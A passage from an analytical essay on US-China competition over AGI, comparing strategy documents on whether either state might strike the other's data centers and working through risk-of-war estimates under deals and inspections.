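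Through inspections, each government also learns where the other's chips are. This makes cheating dangerous while the deal holds, but if it collapsed, either side could use that information to choose targets. If the information raised an attack's chance of success from 50% to 80%, and the danger of subjugation returned to 30%, Beijing would accept a risk of war of up to 30%, compared with about 19% before the deal. Years of equal progress might have removed the American lead by then, which would reduce the danger of subjugation. Alexander recognizes that such agreements are fragile, citing the nuclear deal with Iran. That fragility is one reason the plan aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

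### The burden of proof on each side

| Document | Attack by the United States | Attack by China |
|---|---|---|
| *Superpowers and AGI* | Strikes are an option, after work on intelligence, targets and the risk of war | Sabotage is an option for whichever state is behind |
| Anthropic's *2028* | None; Washington relies on export controls | None; the American lead deters aggression |
| Plan A, as Alexander summarizes it | None; Washington offers a deal | None; China prefers an enforced tie |

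Stokes asks for substantial justification before an American strike, and he counts the danger of war against it. His recommendations do not include a matching exercise on when China might intervene to stop an American AGI. They also do not cover protecting American data centers from attack, which is central to Frelinger and Mueller's strategy.

The difference is understandable in a report for American policymakers, who have to decide whether the United States should strike, which raises questions of law, evidence and escalation. When American authors write about China, they usually ask whether it would strike, and a strong motive can seem enough to answer that. Alexander's 2025 thought experiment about Chinese missiles, for instance, never reaches the American response. *AI 2027* is an exception, because its White House orders a plan for strikes on China with little discussion of the risk.

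A Chinese government considering a strike would need reliable intelligence, reachable targets and an estimate of the risk of war, just as an American one would, and its position would be worse. American bombers and submarines can reach data centers across much of China, while most of China's conventional missiles cannot reach the continental United States. If an attack had a 50% chance of success for Washington but only 20% for Beijing, and everything else were equal, the highest acceptable risk of war would be about 19% for the Americans and 7.5% for the Chinese. A scenario that sets these conditions for an American strike should therefore require at least as much before China fires first.
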